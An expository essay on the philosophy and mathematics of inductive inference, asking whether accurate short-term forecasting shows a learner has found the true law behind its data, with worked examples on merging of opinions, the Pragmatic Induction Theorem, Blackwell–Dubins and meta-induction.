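# Does accurate short-term prediction show that a learner has found the true law behind its data?

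## What it means to predict well and what it means to find the law

Inductive inference is reasoning from what someone has observed to what they have not, and it can end in a forecast or a general law. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates both with David Hume's example of bread. After eating many nourishing loaves, a person may expect the next similar loaf to nourish, and may also conclude that all bread of this sort nourishes. Because the law covers every such loaf, the forecast about the next one can come true while the law is false. Hume doubted that reason could support either inference. A narrower question is whether a learner's continued success at forecasting shows that it has found the law that produces the data.

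### A long run of 1s

Suppose an observer sees a 0 or a 1 each period and for a long time has seen only 1s. The law "always 1" fits the data, but "1 up to period N, then 0 forever" also fits for any N that the observer has not yet passed. Further 1s only make the earliest possible switch later. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, the economic theorists Pomatto and Sandroni (2018) distinguish a sceptic's doubt about whether data can show that nature follows any law at all from the doubt about whether data can pick out the true law if there is one.

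A data-generating law is the rule that produces the digits. Formally, it is a probability measure over infinite sequences, as in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009). The measure gives a probability to each event about the sequence, such as "the third digit is 0" or "the share of 1s settles at 65%". The law "always 1" puts probability 1 on a single sequence. A biased coin's law spreads probability over uncountably many sequences.

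The learner does not know the law, and starts from a prior, which is a measure of the learner's own over the same sequences. Bayes's rule then turns the prior into a posterior: the new probability of A after seeing B is P(A and B) / P(B). Suppose the learner gives 1/2 to "always 1" and divides the other half among the switching laws, with 1/4 for N = 1, 1/8 for N = 2 and so on. After t digits, all of them 1s, the switching laws with N below t are dead, and those that remain had a prior probability of 1/2^t in total. The posterior on "always 1" is therefore

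(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2^t),

which is 0.8 after three 1s and 512/513 after ten.

The learner did learn from experience, but much of its prediction came from its prior. Neth (2026) points out in *Gruesome predictions* that a Bayesian's prior already contains their policy for responding to evidence before any evidence arrives. If the learner had given every sequence of a given length the same probability, the chance of another 1 after a thousand 1s would still have been exactly one half.

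The learner's probability measure is also easy to confuse with the law that generates the data. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the example of repeated draws, with replacement, from an urn of unknown composition. The draws are physically independent, but the learner treats them as dependent because each one carries information about what the urn holds. The two descriptions don't contradict each other, because the learner's forecasts describe how the learner learns.

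A coherent learner's beliefs obey the axioms of probability, and the learner updates them by Bayes's rule. Everyone in this literature accepts finite additivity, the axiom that the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this sum to an infinite list of mutually exclusive events. Whether to require it is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*.

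The run of 1s shows why the choice between countable and finite additivity matters. A second learner also gives 1/2 to "always 1" and 1/2 to "a switch will come at some point", but gives every particular N probability 0, as in a fair lottery with a ticket for each whole number. Countable additivity forbids this because infinitely many zeros would have to add up to 1/2, but finite additivity allows it. Any finite run of 1s rules out only finitely many values of N, all of which already had probability 0, so the learner's posterior on "always 1" stays at 1/2 forever. Yet the learner gives probability 1 to the next digit being a 1, and to the next thousand digits all being 1s. Pomatto and Sandroni use a distribution of this kind in one of their proofs.

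### How far apart two forecasts are

A k-step forecast is the set of probabilities that a learner gives, after some history, to the possible strings of the next k digits. The number k is its horizon. To compare a forecast with the truth one needs a distance, and the usual choice is the largest disagreement over any event. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, write P for the learner's belief and Q for the data-generating process, and take the largest value of

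|P(E | history) − Q(E | history)|

over all events E. It runs from 0, for complete agreement, to 1.

Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, distinguishes two standards that differ in which events they cover. A learner's forecasts weakly merge with the law if, for every fixed k, the distance between the forecasts and the law's probabilities goes to zero over events that the next k digits decide. Strong merging, which Noguchi calls simply "merging", requires the same over all events, including those that no finite amount of data could settle.

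Suppose that "always 1" is true and ten 1s have appeared. The first learner's probability for the next digit is off by 1/1026, and its largest error over all events is 1/513. The lottery learner makes no error about any finite number of future digits, but its largest error over all events is one half, because it gives probability one half to the event "every digit from now on is 1".

### Where the question comes from, and what "correct" can mean

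In section 6 of their paper, Pomatto and Sandroni turn from eternal laws to what they call the practical future. Someone who has seen many 1s may wonder whether nature produces only 1s, or may wonder only about the next 1000 periods. They use the word "pragmatism" only for the position that a theory accurate within some finite horizon "predicts as if it were correct". On this view, data need not uncover the actual process, or even show that there is a law.

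They turn this into a definition. A learner is pragmatically inductive if, along any sequence that follows a law the learner holds possible, the probability of that law's next k digits goes to 1, for every k. The lottery learner meets this standard on a run of 1s as well as anyone could. Whether that makes the learner correct depends on which of four achievements one has in mind:

1. Short-range accuracy: the k-step forecasts are close to the true ones on the data met so far.
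2. Identification: the posterior on the true law is close to 1.
3. Long-range accuracy: the learner's beliefs about the infinitely distant future are right as well.
4. Accuracy under changed conditions: the learner is right about what would happen if someone interfered with the process, or if its surroundings changed.

A learner that identifies the true law also predicts accurately at both short and long range. If it gives the true law a posterior probability of w, its forecast for any event differs from the true probability by at most 1 − w, because all the other laws together carry only 1 − w of the weight.

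A learner can predict well without finding the true law. Pomatto and Sandroni mention processes that differ only in the first period. Suppose two processes are both fair coins from the second toss on, but the first toss gives a 1 with probability 0.9 under one process and 0.1 under the other. A learner who starts by giving the two processes equal probability and then sees a 1 will give the first process probability 0.9. Later tosses cannot change that probability, because both processes give them the same odds. From the second toss on, the learner's forecasts match the true probabilities exactly. The learner seems to be missing nothing important, which suggests that identification can be too strict a requirement.

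Short-range predictions can be accurate while long-range ones fail, even for a simple coin. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two learners who watch a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.65. One starts by putting the chance of a 1 at about 0.11 and the other at about 0.89, and both approach 0.65 as the tosses accumulate. But each learner has a smooth prior over all possible biases, and so assigns probability 0 to the event that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65, which has probability 1 under the true law. No finite amount of data changes this, so the distance between either learner and the truth, measured over all events, stays at its maximum.

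This is less serious than it sounds, because both learners will become nearly certain that the frequency lies between 0.64 and 0.66. A different prior would not meet the strict standard for every coin either. Ryabko notes that no single predictor can get the probabilities of all future events right in the limit for every possible bias. Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 0 with probability (number of 0s so far + 1) / (number of tosses + 2), does get the probabilities for the next toss right in the limit, whatever the bias. Ryabko suggests that the strict standard may be stronger than many applications need.

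Even a learner who knows the measure exactly may be unable to predict what happens when conditions change. Suppose the digit is 1 whenever a certain lamp is on, and the lamp may be wired through a wall switch or directly to the mains. As long as the switch stays on, both wirings produce only 1s, so they have the same measure over sequences. Knowing that measure would not tell the learner what flipping the switch would do. The learner has the law in the sense defined above, but people who ask for "the true law" often want to know the wiring too.

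### Why exact forecasts would settle the matter

Prediction and law are closer than these cases suggest. The probability of any finite string is a product of one-step forecasts, by the chain rule:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The probability of 1, 1, 0, for instance, is the chance of a 1 at the start, times the chance of a 1 after a 1, times the chance of a 0 after two 1s. A learner whose one-step forecast is exactly right after every possible history therefore has the right probability for every finite string. Given countable additivity, these probabilities determine the whole measure over infinite sequences. Fortini and Petrone cite the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, by which a complete set of one-step forecasts corresponds to exactly one such measure.

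Noguchi observes that changing the forecasts made after histories of probability zero does not alter the measure. Without countable additivity, forecasts no longer determine the measure. Pomatto and Sandroni construct two finitely additive measures that agree on every finite history, but one assigns probability one to the sequence following some law and the other assigns it probability zero.

If forecasts were exact after every history, little would be left to ask except how the learner produces them. In practice forecasts are only approximately right, and small errors add up. Suppose the truth is "always 1" and a forecaster gives each next digit a 99.9% chance of being 1, independently of the rest. The forecaster is nearly perfect one step ahead, but gives a run of 1000 further 1s a probability of only about 0.37, and an endless run a probability of 0. This problem disappears in the limit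 for any horizon k fixed in advance, because forecasts that become exactly right one step ahead also become right k steps ahead, a result that Noguchi takes from Lehrer and Smorodinsky.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. They count a model as having recovered such a world if it allows exactly the sequences that the rules allow, and they prove that this is equivalent to getting the set of valid next moves exactly right after every valid history. But a model can be nearly right without recovering the world. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1000, and may choose any column that is not full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, still makes a valid move in more than 99% of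 states.

A learner's actual success also covers only the one history it has seen. A learner that has seen only 1s has tested its forecasts after unbroken runs of 1s, but it has no evidence about its forecast after 1, 1, 0, even if the true law initially made that history quite likely. Its success may also be limited to the conditions under which it was tested. Vafa and colleagues trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks proposed a legal next turn nearly every time, but their route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

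People who accept this mathematics still disagree about what accurate forecasts show. Pragmatists hold that accuracy over a bounded future is all the correctness anyone needs. They can appeal to Pomatto and Sandroni's Pragmatic Induction Theorem, by which every coherent learner who considers a law possible will, if the data follow that law, eventually forecast the next k digits with near certainty. A more ambitious view is that enough data lead a suitably open-minded learner to the law itself. Its main support is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962, which gives conditions for strong merging. Others maintain that accurate prediction never settles which law is true, because rival laws fit the same record and differ only later, as in Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds that are "grue", meaning green if observed early and blue if observed late.

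## The view that accurate near-term prediction is enough

Most forecasts are needed only for a limited time. A farmer wants to know about this season and an insurer about the next few decades, and neither is harmed if the regularity they rely on breaks down in a million years. In 1912, Bertrand Russell distinguished successful expectation from the discovery of universal laws, as Pomatto and Sandroni note. Their theorem gives pragmatists stronger support, because it guarantees that learners who may never find the law will eventually make accurate short-term predictions.

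### The Pragmatic Induction Theorem

The theorem concerns a learner who watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and it rests on three assumptions:

1. The learner counts some of the possible sequences as lawful, and there are only countably many of these, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Each lawful sequence has a positive prior probability, and so does the possibility that the data follow no law.
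3. Every finite history fits some lawful sequences and some lawless ones, so data can never settle the question by deduction.

The learner can choose any countable set of sequences to count as lawful. One choice is the computable sequences, which are those that some program could print digit by digit, such as the binary digits of π. The set must be countable for every sequence in it to have positive probability, because at most nine sequences can each have a probability above 1/10, at most 99 can each have one above 1/100, and so on. The laws here are deterministic, so they don't include a biased coin.

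Given these assumptions, every coherent learner is pragmatically inductive, so for every k, its k-step forecasts approach certainty on lawful data. The theorem does not require countable additivity. It also gives a similar guarantee for lawless data, which matters less here.

The forecasting half has a short proof. P denotes the learner's beliefs, ω the true sequence, and ω^t the event that the first t digits match those of ω.

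1. *Restrict the beliefs to finite histories.* Keep only the probabilities that P gives to events about finitely many digits. Set aside its probabilities for everything else, including "always 1" and "some law holds".
2. *Extend the restriction to a countably additive measure.* No event about finitely many digits divides into infinitely many non-empty events of the same kind, so the restricted probabilities cannot violate countable additivity. By a standard result, Carathéodory's theorem, they extend to a countably additive measure Pσ that covers infinite sequences too.
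3. *Show that the true path keeps positive probability.* The events ω^1, ω^2, ω^3 and so on shrink down to ω itself, so countable additivity makes Pσ(ω) the limit of Pσ(ω^t). Each Pσ(ω^t) equals P(ω^t), which is at least P(ω). Hence Pσ(ω) ≥ P(ω) > 0.
4. *Conclude that the k-step forecasts of Pσ go to 1.* By Bayes's rule, Pσ(ω | ω^t) = Pσ(ω) / Pσ(ω^t). The denominator tends to the numerator, which is positive, so the ratio tends to 1. The next k digits are at least as likely to match ω as all the remaining digits are, so their probability tends to 1 as well.
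5. *Return to the learner's own beliefs.* A k-step forecast is a ratio of two probabilities of finite histories, and P and Pσ agree on all of those. So the forecasts of P also go to 1.

The lottery learner of the previous section shows the effect of going through Pσ. Its probability for "always 1" stays at 1/2 forever, but it gives t 1s in a row probability 1 for every t, so the measure built in step 2 gives "always 1" probability 1. A person who is certain of the law and a person who always gives it probability 1/2 therefore make identical forecasts of every finite string. No bet that pays out by a fixed date could distinguish them, so a pragmatist will ask what difference their remaining disagreement makes.

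An even shorter argument gives the same result and a numerical bound. The probability P(ω^t) never rises as t grows and never falls below P(ω). Each time the learner gives the digit that comes next a probability of 1/2 or less, P(ω^t) at least halves. If the true law had a prior probability of one in a thousand, this can happen at most nine times, however long the sequence runs, because ten halvings would take the probability below 1/1000. For a prior of one in a billion, the limit is 29.

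Neither the theorem nor this count determines when the mistakes will come. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, points out that for any finite amount of evidence there is a prior biased enough to outweigh it. A learner who gives all sequences of the same length the same probability never learns, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because each infinite sequence then has probability 0.

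### A thousand 1s

Suppose a learner gives 1/2 to "always 1" and shares the other half among the laws "1 up to period N, then 0", in proportion to 1/(N(N+1)). (This learner gives lawless sequences no probability, but the forecasting half of the proof never uses that part of the assumptions.) The weights suit hand calculation because 1/(N(N+1)) = 1/N − 1/(N+1), so that in a sum of consecutive terms almost everything cancels. After t 1s, the switching laws still alive are those with N at least t, and their weights add up to 1/t. The posterior of "always 1" is therefore

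(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/(2t)) = t/(t + 1).

A 0 will turn up within the next k digits if N lies between t and t + k − 1. The weights in that range add up to 1/t − 1/(t + k), and Bayes's rule turns this into a probability of

k / ((t + 1)(t + k)).

With t = k = 1,000 this is 1/2002, or about 0.0005.

| 1s seen so far | Doubt about "always 1" | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance of a 0 in the next 1,000 digits |
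|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0083 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000091 |

The learner's doubt about the next digit falls like 1/t², faster than its doubt about the law, which falls like 1/t. This favours the pragmatist, since someone who needs only the next digit can be confident long before someone who wants the law. But the advantage shrinks as the number of digits to be predicted grows relative to the number already seen. After ten 1s, nearly all of the learner's doubt about the law is also doubt about the next thousand digits. The theorem's guarantee covers a "bounded future" of any length, but the learner may have to wait a long time before the guarantee is useful.

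### When the law involves chance

If the data come from a biased coin, no learner can reliably give the next digits a probability near 1. The best it can do is match the law's probabilities. In *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1992; journal version 1994), Kalai and Lehrer relaxed an older, stricter standard to fit this goal. The new standard was weak merging, which, as the previous section explained, requires forecasts for every fixed horizon to approach the law's probabilities. In Noguchi's formulation, this must happen with probability 1 under the law, so forecasts may fail on a set of histories to which the law gives probability 0.

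Economists adopted the standard because of repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and each is unsure what strategy the others follow. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that if every player's beliefs strongly merge with the truth, so that they become accurate even about the infinitely distant future, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. But players in these models usually discount payoffs, valuing them less the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, everything after the first 50 periods carries 0.9^50, or about half of one percent, of the total weight. Accuracy about the distant future is therefore almost useless to these players, and Noguchi reports that later work found weak merging sufficient for learning to play an equilibrium.

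Weak merging is also much easier to achieve. Noguchi shows that a single prior can weakly merge with every Markov law, meaning every law under which the next outcome's probabilities depend only on some fixed number of the most recent outcomes. Noguchi's more general result uses conditioning rules, which sort all past histories into finitely many classes, for instance by the last two outcomes or by whether the date is odd or even. A single prior can weakly merge with every law in a given set exactly when some countable list of these rules is enough to approximate each law as closely as desired from some period on.

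No prior weakly merges with every law. For any learner, there is a sequence in which each digit is the one that the learner thought less likely. Under the law that produces exactly this sequence, the learner's forecast is off by at least one half at every step. According to *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), two learners whose priors are picked at random, under a very permissive definition of a random pick, have no chance of coming to agree on the probability that the next digit is a 1, even though they watch the same data. So even near-term accuracy depends on a prior that suits the process, and a pragmatist needs some reason to think that the learner has one.

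### Stationary processes

For one large class of processes, called stationary, a learner only has to be right that the process belongs to the class. In a stationary process, the probability of any pattern is the same whenever one starts to look. Examples include the urn, the biased coin, and an economy whose good and bad years are noisy signs of a hidden state that changes at random. A learner who believes that a process is stationary but does not know which one it is can treat it as a mixture of simpler, "ergodic" processes, in each of which the long-run frequency of every block of outcomes equals its probability. The ergodic process that generates the data then serves as the law.

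Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2013), in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, proved that at almost all times such a learner's near-term forecasts are close to those of someone who knows the true component, in the sense that the average error over the first n periods goes to zero. Lehrer and Smorodinsky had introduced this standard, called almost weak merging, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*. They showed that it often holds without absolute continuity, the condition for strong merging, which requires the learner to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true law.

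The theorem is not obvious, because a learner who has seen n outcomes has seen just one block of length n and none of length n + 1, yet the right forecast depends on how probable such long blocks are. The proof gets round this with an imaginary observer who has watched the process since the infinite past:

1. Forecasts from the last n days settle down, as n grows, to the forecast from the entire infinite past.
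2. In a stationary process the date makes no difference. A learner who started n days ago is in the same position as anyone who looks back n days, so the learner's average distance from the imaginary observer goes to zero.
3. The same argument applies to a second learner who started at the same time but also knows the true long-run frequencies.
4. The infinite past already reveals those frequencies, so both learners approach the same imaginary observer, and therefore each other.

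Al-Najjar and Shmaya give a counterexample that shows why the qualification "almost all times" is needed. In each period war breaks out with probability 1/2. If it does not, the economy is good or bad, depending only on the number of peaceful periods since the last war. The learner doesn't know this table ("after one peaceful period, good; after two, bad" and so on), so it starts by treating each entry as a separate coin toss and fills in the entries as the data arrive. But eventually peace lasts longer than ever before, and the learner can only assign probability 1/2 to war, 1/4 to a good economy and 1/4 to a bad one. Someone who knew the table would assign 1/2 to war and 1/2 to the correct economic outcome. These errors never stop, because there is always a longer peace to come, but they become very rare. In a million periods the longest peace will last about 20 periods, and the learner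 will reach an unfilled entry only a few dozen times.

Al-Najjar and Shmaya consider a learner who chooses an action every period and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. They show that for any tolerance ε, over a long enough time, the strategy that looks best to the learner has an average expected payoff within ε of the best achievable by someone who knew the truth. A few dozen bad choices in a million periods barely lower the average. This result depends partly on the fixed ceiling on payoffs. If the stakes in the war example grew quickly with the length of the peace, the learner would be ignorant exactly when errors mattered most. The result also assumes a patient learner, since an error that is rare over a million periods may still fall in the one period that an impatient learner cares about.

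Stationarity is a strong assumption too. It suits an observer who arrives at no special moment and has no influence on the process, as Al-Najjar and Shmaya acknowledge, but not a trader whose own orders move the price. It also excludes laws such as "1 up to period N, then 0".

Al-Najjar and Shmaya also give the pragmatist an argument against caring too much about the law. In an example they take from Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, a learner watches a fair coin but treats every infinite sequence of heads and tails as a separate "law". Each toss rules out the sequences that disagree with it, and in a standard technical sense the learner's posterior converges to the true sequence. However, no single sequence ever gets a positive probability, and the forecast for the next toss stays at one half, so the learner gets no better at predicting. The example depends on an odd choice of what to call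 a law, but it shows that convergence to a true hypothesis has no practical value unless the hypotheses carry information about what comes next.

### De Finetti and conditional probability

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held a more radical version of this position. Pomatto and Sandroni quote a passage from his *Theory of Probability* (1970) in which he credits Hume with posing the problem of induction correctly and says that his own approach has in effect solved it without mentioning it: "Everything reduces to the notion of conditional probability". Before seeing any data, a coherent person has a probability for "1,000 1s" and for "1,000 1s and then another". Dividing the second by the first gives the probability the person should assign to another 1 after seeing 1,000 of them. On de Finetti's view, there is no further step from past to future to justify.

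De Finetti mostly worked this out for exchangeable beliefs, in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter, so 1, 1, 0 is as probable as 0, 1, 1. By his representation theorem, someone with such beliefs about an endless sequence reasons as if about a coin of unknown bias, and in ordinary cases their forecasts move towards the observed frequency. Pomatto and Sandroni object that exchangeability is itself an assumption about how the future relates to the past. It rules out simple laws like "1 up to period N, then 0", because a learner who gave that sequence a positive probability would have to give the same probability to each of its infinitely many reorderings. The Pragmatic Induction Theorem needs no such assumption, and Pomatto and Sandroni offer it to make de Finetti's view precise.

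Even so, the view accounts for how beliefs change and leaves open why anyone should start with one set of beliefs and not another. Noguchi cites a complaint by Gilboa and colleagues that Bayesian learning is only the updating of a given prior and has nothing to offer on where priors come from. De Finetti could answer that coherence is all that anyone can demand of a prior. But someone who wants to know whether to trust a forecast will hardly be satisfied to hear that it follows from what the forecaster believed all along. (Whether the theorem's confidence is a merit or a kind of arrogance is a separate dispute, which Pomatto and Sandroni leave unresolved.)

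### Prediction without a prior over laws

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz's defence of prediction needs no prior over laws. It builds on Hans Reichenbach's argument from the 1930s that induction will work if any method will. But in a world without stable frequencies, induction could fail while a clairvoyant might still predict perfectly. Schurz therefore applies induction to the methods themselves. A meta-inductivist records how well each available method has done, whether science, guesswork or clairvoyance, and combines their forecasts to make a new one.

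In each round, m methods and the meta-inductivist predict the next event with a number between 0 and 1, and each earns a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy. The meta-inductivist's forecast is a weighted average, in which a method's weight grows exponentially with its total score so far. The scoring rule must be such that an average of several forecasts never does worse than those forecasts do on average, as is true of squared error. Then after n rounds, whatever the events, the meta-inductivist's average score falls short of the best method's by at most

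1.77 · √(ln m / n).

With ten methods this comes to 0.085 after a thousand rounds and 0.0027 after a million.

Copying the current leader would not give this guarantee. Suppose one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and each event contradicts whichever method is ahead. Each method is right about half the time, but someone who copies the leader is wrong every time. The meta-inductivist avoids this by averaging the methods' predictions.

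Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the procedure's weights are exactly the posteriors that Bayes's rule produces from equal priors when forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With this scoring, the total shortfall never exceeds ln m, however long the game lasts. With 1,000 methods, one of which is always certain and right, this again allows at most nine forecasts that give the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 or less.

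Schurz's argument for ordinary induction then has two steps. The first is a mathematical proof, which needs no assumptions about the world, that meta-induction is optimal in the sense above. The second is the observation that inductive methods, including those of science, have so far done better than their rivals, so meta-induction currently favours them. The second step relies on past success, but Schurz denies that this is circular, on the grounds that the first step already justifies doing so.

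Sterkenburg thinks this may be as close to a justification of induction as anyone can get, but finds its conclusion narrower than Schurz intended. Science's track record must be so much better than its rivals' that science gets nearly all the weight. Otherwise, many weak rivals could together shift the combined forecast away from science's. Even then, the argument supports following science's forecast only "for now", because science could start to fail tomorrow, and the meta-inductivist would then stop following it.

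Others doubt that the argument establishes even this much. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that a justification for one method does not carry over to another merely because they make the same forecasts. A coin toss may happen to agree with careful scientific reasoning, but that is no reason to trust the coin. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, considers methods that have agreed with induction in every round so far but will depart from it tomorrow or the day after. Their records are identical to induction's, so the meta-inductivist gives them the same weight. If the pool contains only induction and a method that predicts the opposite from tomorrow on, the meta-inductivist's forecast for tomorrow is one half.

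Schurz would exclude such methods from the pool because they are more complex, but Bakshi replies that a preference for simple methods is already an assumption about the world. Bakshi seems to be right. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because it limits the average shortfall over many rounds, and one bad round hardly changes that average. But it gives no particular support to the next forecast, which is what a pragmatist most wants. The Bayesian learner in the run-of-1s example avoided this problem only because its prior gave little weight to late switches.

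Sterkenburg's later paper *On Explaining the Success of Induction* (2021) argues that Schurz has not justified the assumption that our environment is friendly to induction. In his 2024 reply, Schurz divides the criticism into two objections. The first is that the justification holds only relative to present evidence. Schurz accepts this but finds it harmless, since the same is true of any scientific theory. The second, which he calls a genuine challenge, is that the justification covers only the next event and no generalisation.

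To meet it, Schurz changes the games so that methods must also predict events far ahead and cope with events that occur at the same frequencies but in different orders. Methods may also "predict" past events, provided that nobody used those events in designing them, which makes it possible to test forecasts over the roughly 100,000 years between ice ages. If the combined forecast is nearly the same whatever the order of events and however far ahead they are, it is approximately exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem it amounts to an estimate of a stable statistical frequency. According to Schurz, someone who has to act and has no practical way of doing as well with any other kind of forecast is entitled to believe in that frequency, and so to believe a generalisation.

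The test needs a varied pool of methods. Suppose the chance of a tornado per season will jump from 0.1 to 0.9 fifty seasons from now. A rule that projects the observed frequency does well over short distances and badly over long ones. If it were the only method, the meta-inductivist would copy it and fail to detect the problem. Schurz therefore requires that the pool also contain, for each possible outcome, a method that always gives that outcome a high probability. The method that always gives tornadoes a high probability would then gain weight in the long-distance games, the combined forecast would vary with distance, and the generalisation would fail the test.

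This reply extends the justification well beyond the next event, but only over spans for which someone could check a forecast. Schurz calls claims about such spans weak generalisations. "All ravens are black" is one, since biologists know that the colour could mutate and would vouch for the claim only over perhaps the next 1,000 or 10,000 years. "Salt dissolves in water" is meant as a strong generalisation, true for all time. A strong generalisation and its weak counterpart make the same predictions over any span that anyone can test, so predictive success cannot favour the strong one. The strong one is simpler to state, but Schurz grants that this is a convenience and not evidence of truth. Schurz says chemists believe the strong claim about salt because they take it to follow from how salt and water molecules must behave. This is an inference to the best explanation, which Schurz concedes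 is harder to justify than induction.

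## The view that enough data leads a learner to the law itself

Schurz relies on inference to the best explanation for claims meant to hold for all time. A more ambitious tradition in probability theory holds that data can support such claims directly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the example "all ravens are black", where "all" means every raven in an endless series of observations. If the claim is true and the learner's prior gives some positive weight to the law behind the observations, the learner's probability for the whole claim tends to 1, even though it has seen only finitely many ravens at any point. A learner with such a prior can therefore come to know the law as its forecasts become accurate.

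### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gave a condition under which a learner's forecasts become right about the entire future. Let Q be the data-generating law and P the learner's prior, both countably additive. The condition, called absolute continuity, is that P gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q. P may also give positive probability to events that have zero probability under Q. If the condition holds, then with probability 1 under Q, the learner's forecasts strongly merge with the law, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event goes to zero as the data accumulate.

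The proof, as QuantEcon sets it out, follows the likelihood ratio

Zₙ = Q(first n outcomes) / P(first n outcomes).

A value above 1 means that the law gave the data a higher probability than the learner did.

1. *The ratio settles down.* Given the data so far, the learner's expectation of the next Z equals the current Z. Probabilists call such a process a martingale, and a martingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1. So Zₙ tends to a limit, Z∞, except on a set of sequences to which the learner gives probability 0. By absolute continuity, the law also gives that set probability 0.
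2. *The limit is positive.* Under the law, the event that Z∞ = 0 has probability 0.
3. *The ratio fixes the distance between the forecasts.* The largest disagreement about the future equals the learner's expectation of |Z∞ − Zₙ|, given the data so far, divided by 2Zₙ.
4. *The distance vanishes.* As data accumulate, the learner's expectation of |Z∞ − Zₙ| goes to zero, while 2Zₙ approaches a positive number.

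In the run of 1s, consider the learner who gives "always 1" a prior of 1/2 and gives each later switch half the weight of the one before. For this learner, Z₃ = 1.6, Z₁₀ ≈ 1.996, and Z approaches 2. Each new digit multiplies Z by the law's probability for that digit divided by the learner's, so once Z is nearly constant, the two forecasts must nearly agree on the digits that occur. For a learner who treats the digits as tosses of a fair coin, Z doubles every period without limit. Absolute continuity fails in this case because the learner gives an endless run of 1s probability 0.

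The condition is close to the weakest possible. Leike cites a converse by Kalai and Lehrer: if learner and law agree on which finite histories are possible, strong merging happens only when absolute continuity holds. (How often it holds in practice is a separate and less comfortable matter.)

Strong merging can also be slow. In QuantEcon's coin simulation, after 600 tosses, the two learners with opposite expectations differ by only about 0.011 in their forecasts for the next toss. But they still differ by as much as 0.23 in the probability they give to some events about the whole future, such as "the long-run share of 1s will be above 0.64". This largest difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses.

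### A prior that contains the law

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to include the true law in a list. Suppose the learner considers laws Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, gives each a positive weight, and takes the weighted average of their probabilities as its own:

P(E) = w₁Q₁(E) + w₂Q₂(E) + w₃Q₃(E) + …

If the true law is on the list with weight w, then P(E) is at least w·Q(E) for every event E. So P(E) is positive whenever Q(E) is, and the learner's forecasts strongly merge with the truth. The learner need not favour the true law at the start, and some of the laws may involve chance. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth".

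The ratio Z also shows how close the learner is to identifying the true law. By Bayes's rule, the true law's posterior weight after n outcomes is w·Zₙ, which converges because Zₙ does. On data from the true law, this weight converges to 1, and Zₙ to 1/w, if the true law is mutually singular with every rival on the list, meaning that an infinite record would be enough to tell it apart from each of them. Coins with biases of 0.65 and 0.6, for example, are mutually singular because their long-run frequencies differ.

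A learner can fail to identify the true law when the candidate laws are not mutually singular. With the two processes that differ only in their first toss, the true process's posterior probability stays at 0.9 after a first toss that favours it. But if a rival keeps some posterior weight forever, its forecasts must converge to those of the true law over every horizon. This follows from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, applied to the part of the true law that the rival does not rule out.

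### How much error a learner can make on the way

For a learner whose list includes the true law, there is also a limit on the total error of its forecasts. The usual measure of error here is relative entropy. If the law gives the next digit a probability q of being 1 and the learner gives it p, the relative entropy is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the forecast matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A learner who forecasts 0.5 for a coin with bias 0.65 makes an error of about 0.046 nats per toss.

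The limit takes three steps to derive:

1. The probability of a string is a product of one-step forecasts, so the logarithm of Zₙ is a sum with one term for each step. Under the law, the expected total of the first n one-step errors is therefore the expected value of ln Zₙ.
2. The learner gives every string at least w times its true probability, so Zₙ never exceeds 1/w.
3. The expected total error therefore never exceeds ln(1/w), however large n becomes.

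For a law with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the limit over the infinite future is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. If the prior weight were a million times smaller, the limit would only double. A learner can therefore give the true law a very small prior weight without making many more mistakes.

By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities of any event is at most half the relative entropy. With a limit of 13.9 nats, the expected number of one-step forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most 693, and the expected number off by 0.5 or more is at most 27. For k-step forecasts the limit is k times as large, because each one-step error falls within at most k of the overlapping windows.

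The logarithm of the true law's posterior weight is ln w + ln Zₙ, so its expected rise equals the expected total prediction error so far. A learner whose expected total error reaches the limit, ln(1/w), has identified the law. In the example of two processes that differ only in the first toss, w is 1/2 and the limit is 0.69 nats. The first toss contributes 0.37 nats of expected error. The processes don't differ after that, so the total stays 0.33 nats short of the limit and the learner never identifies the law.

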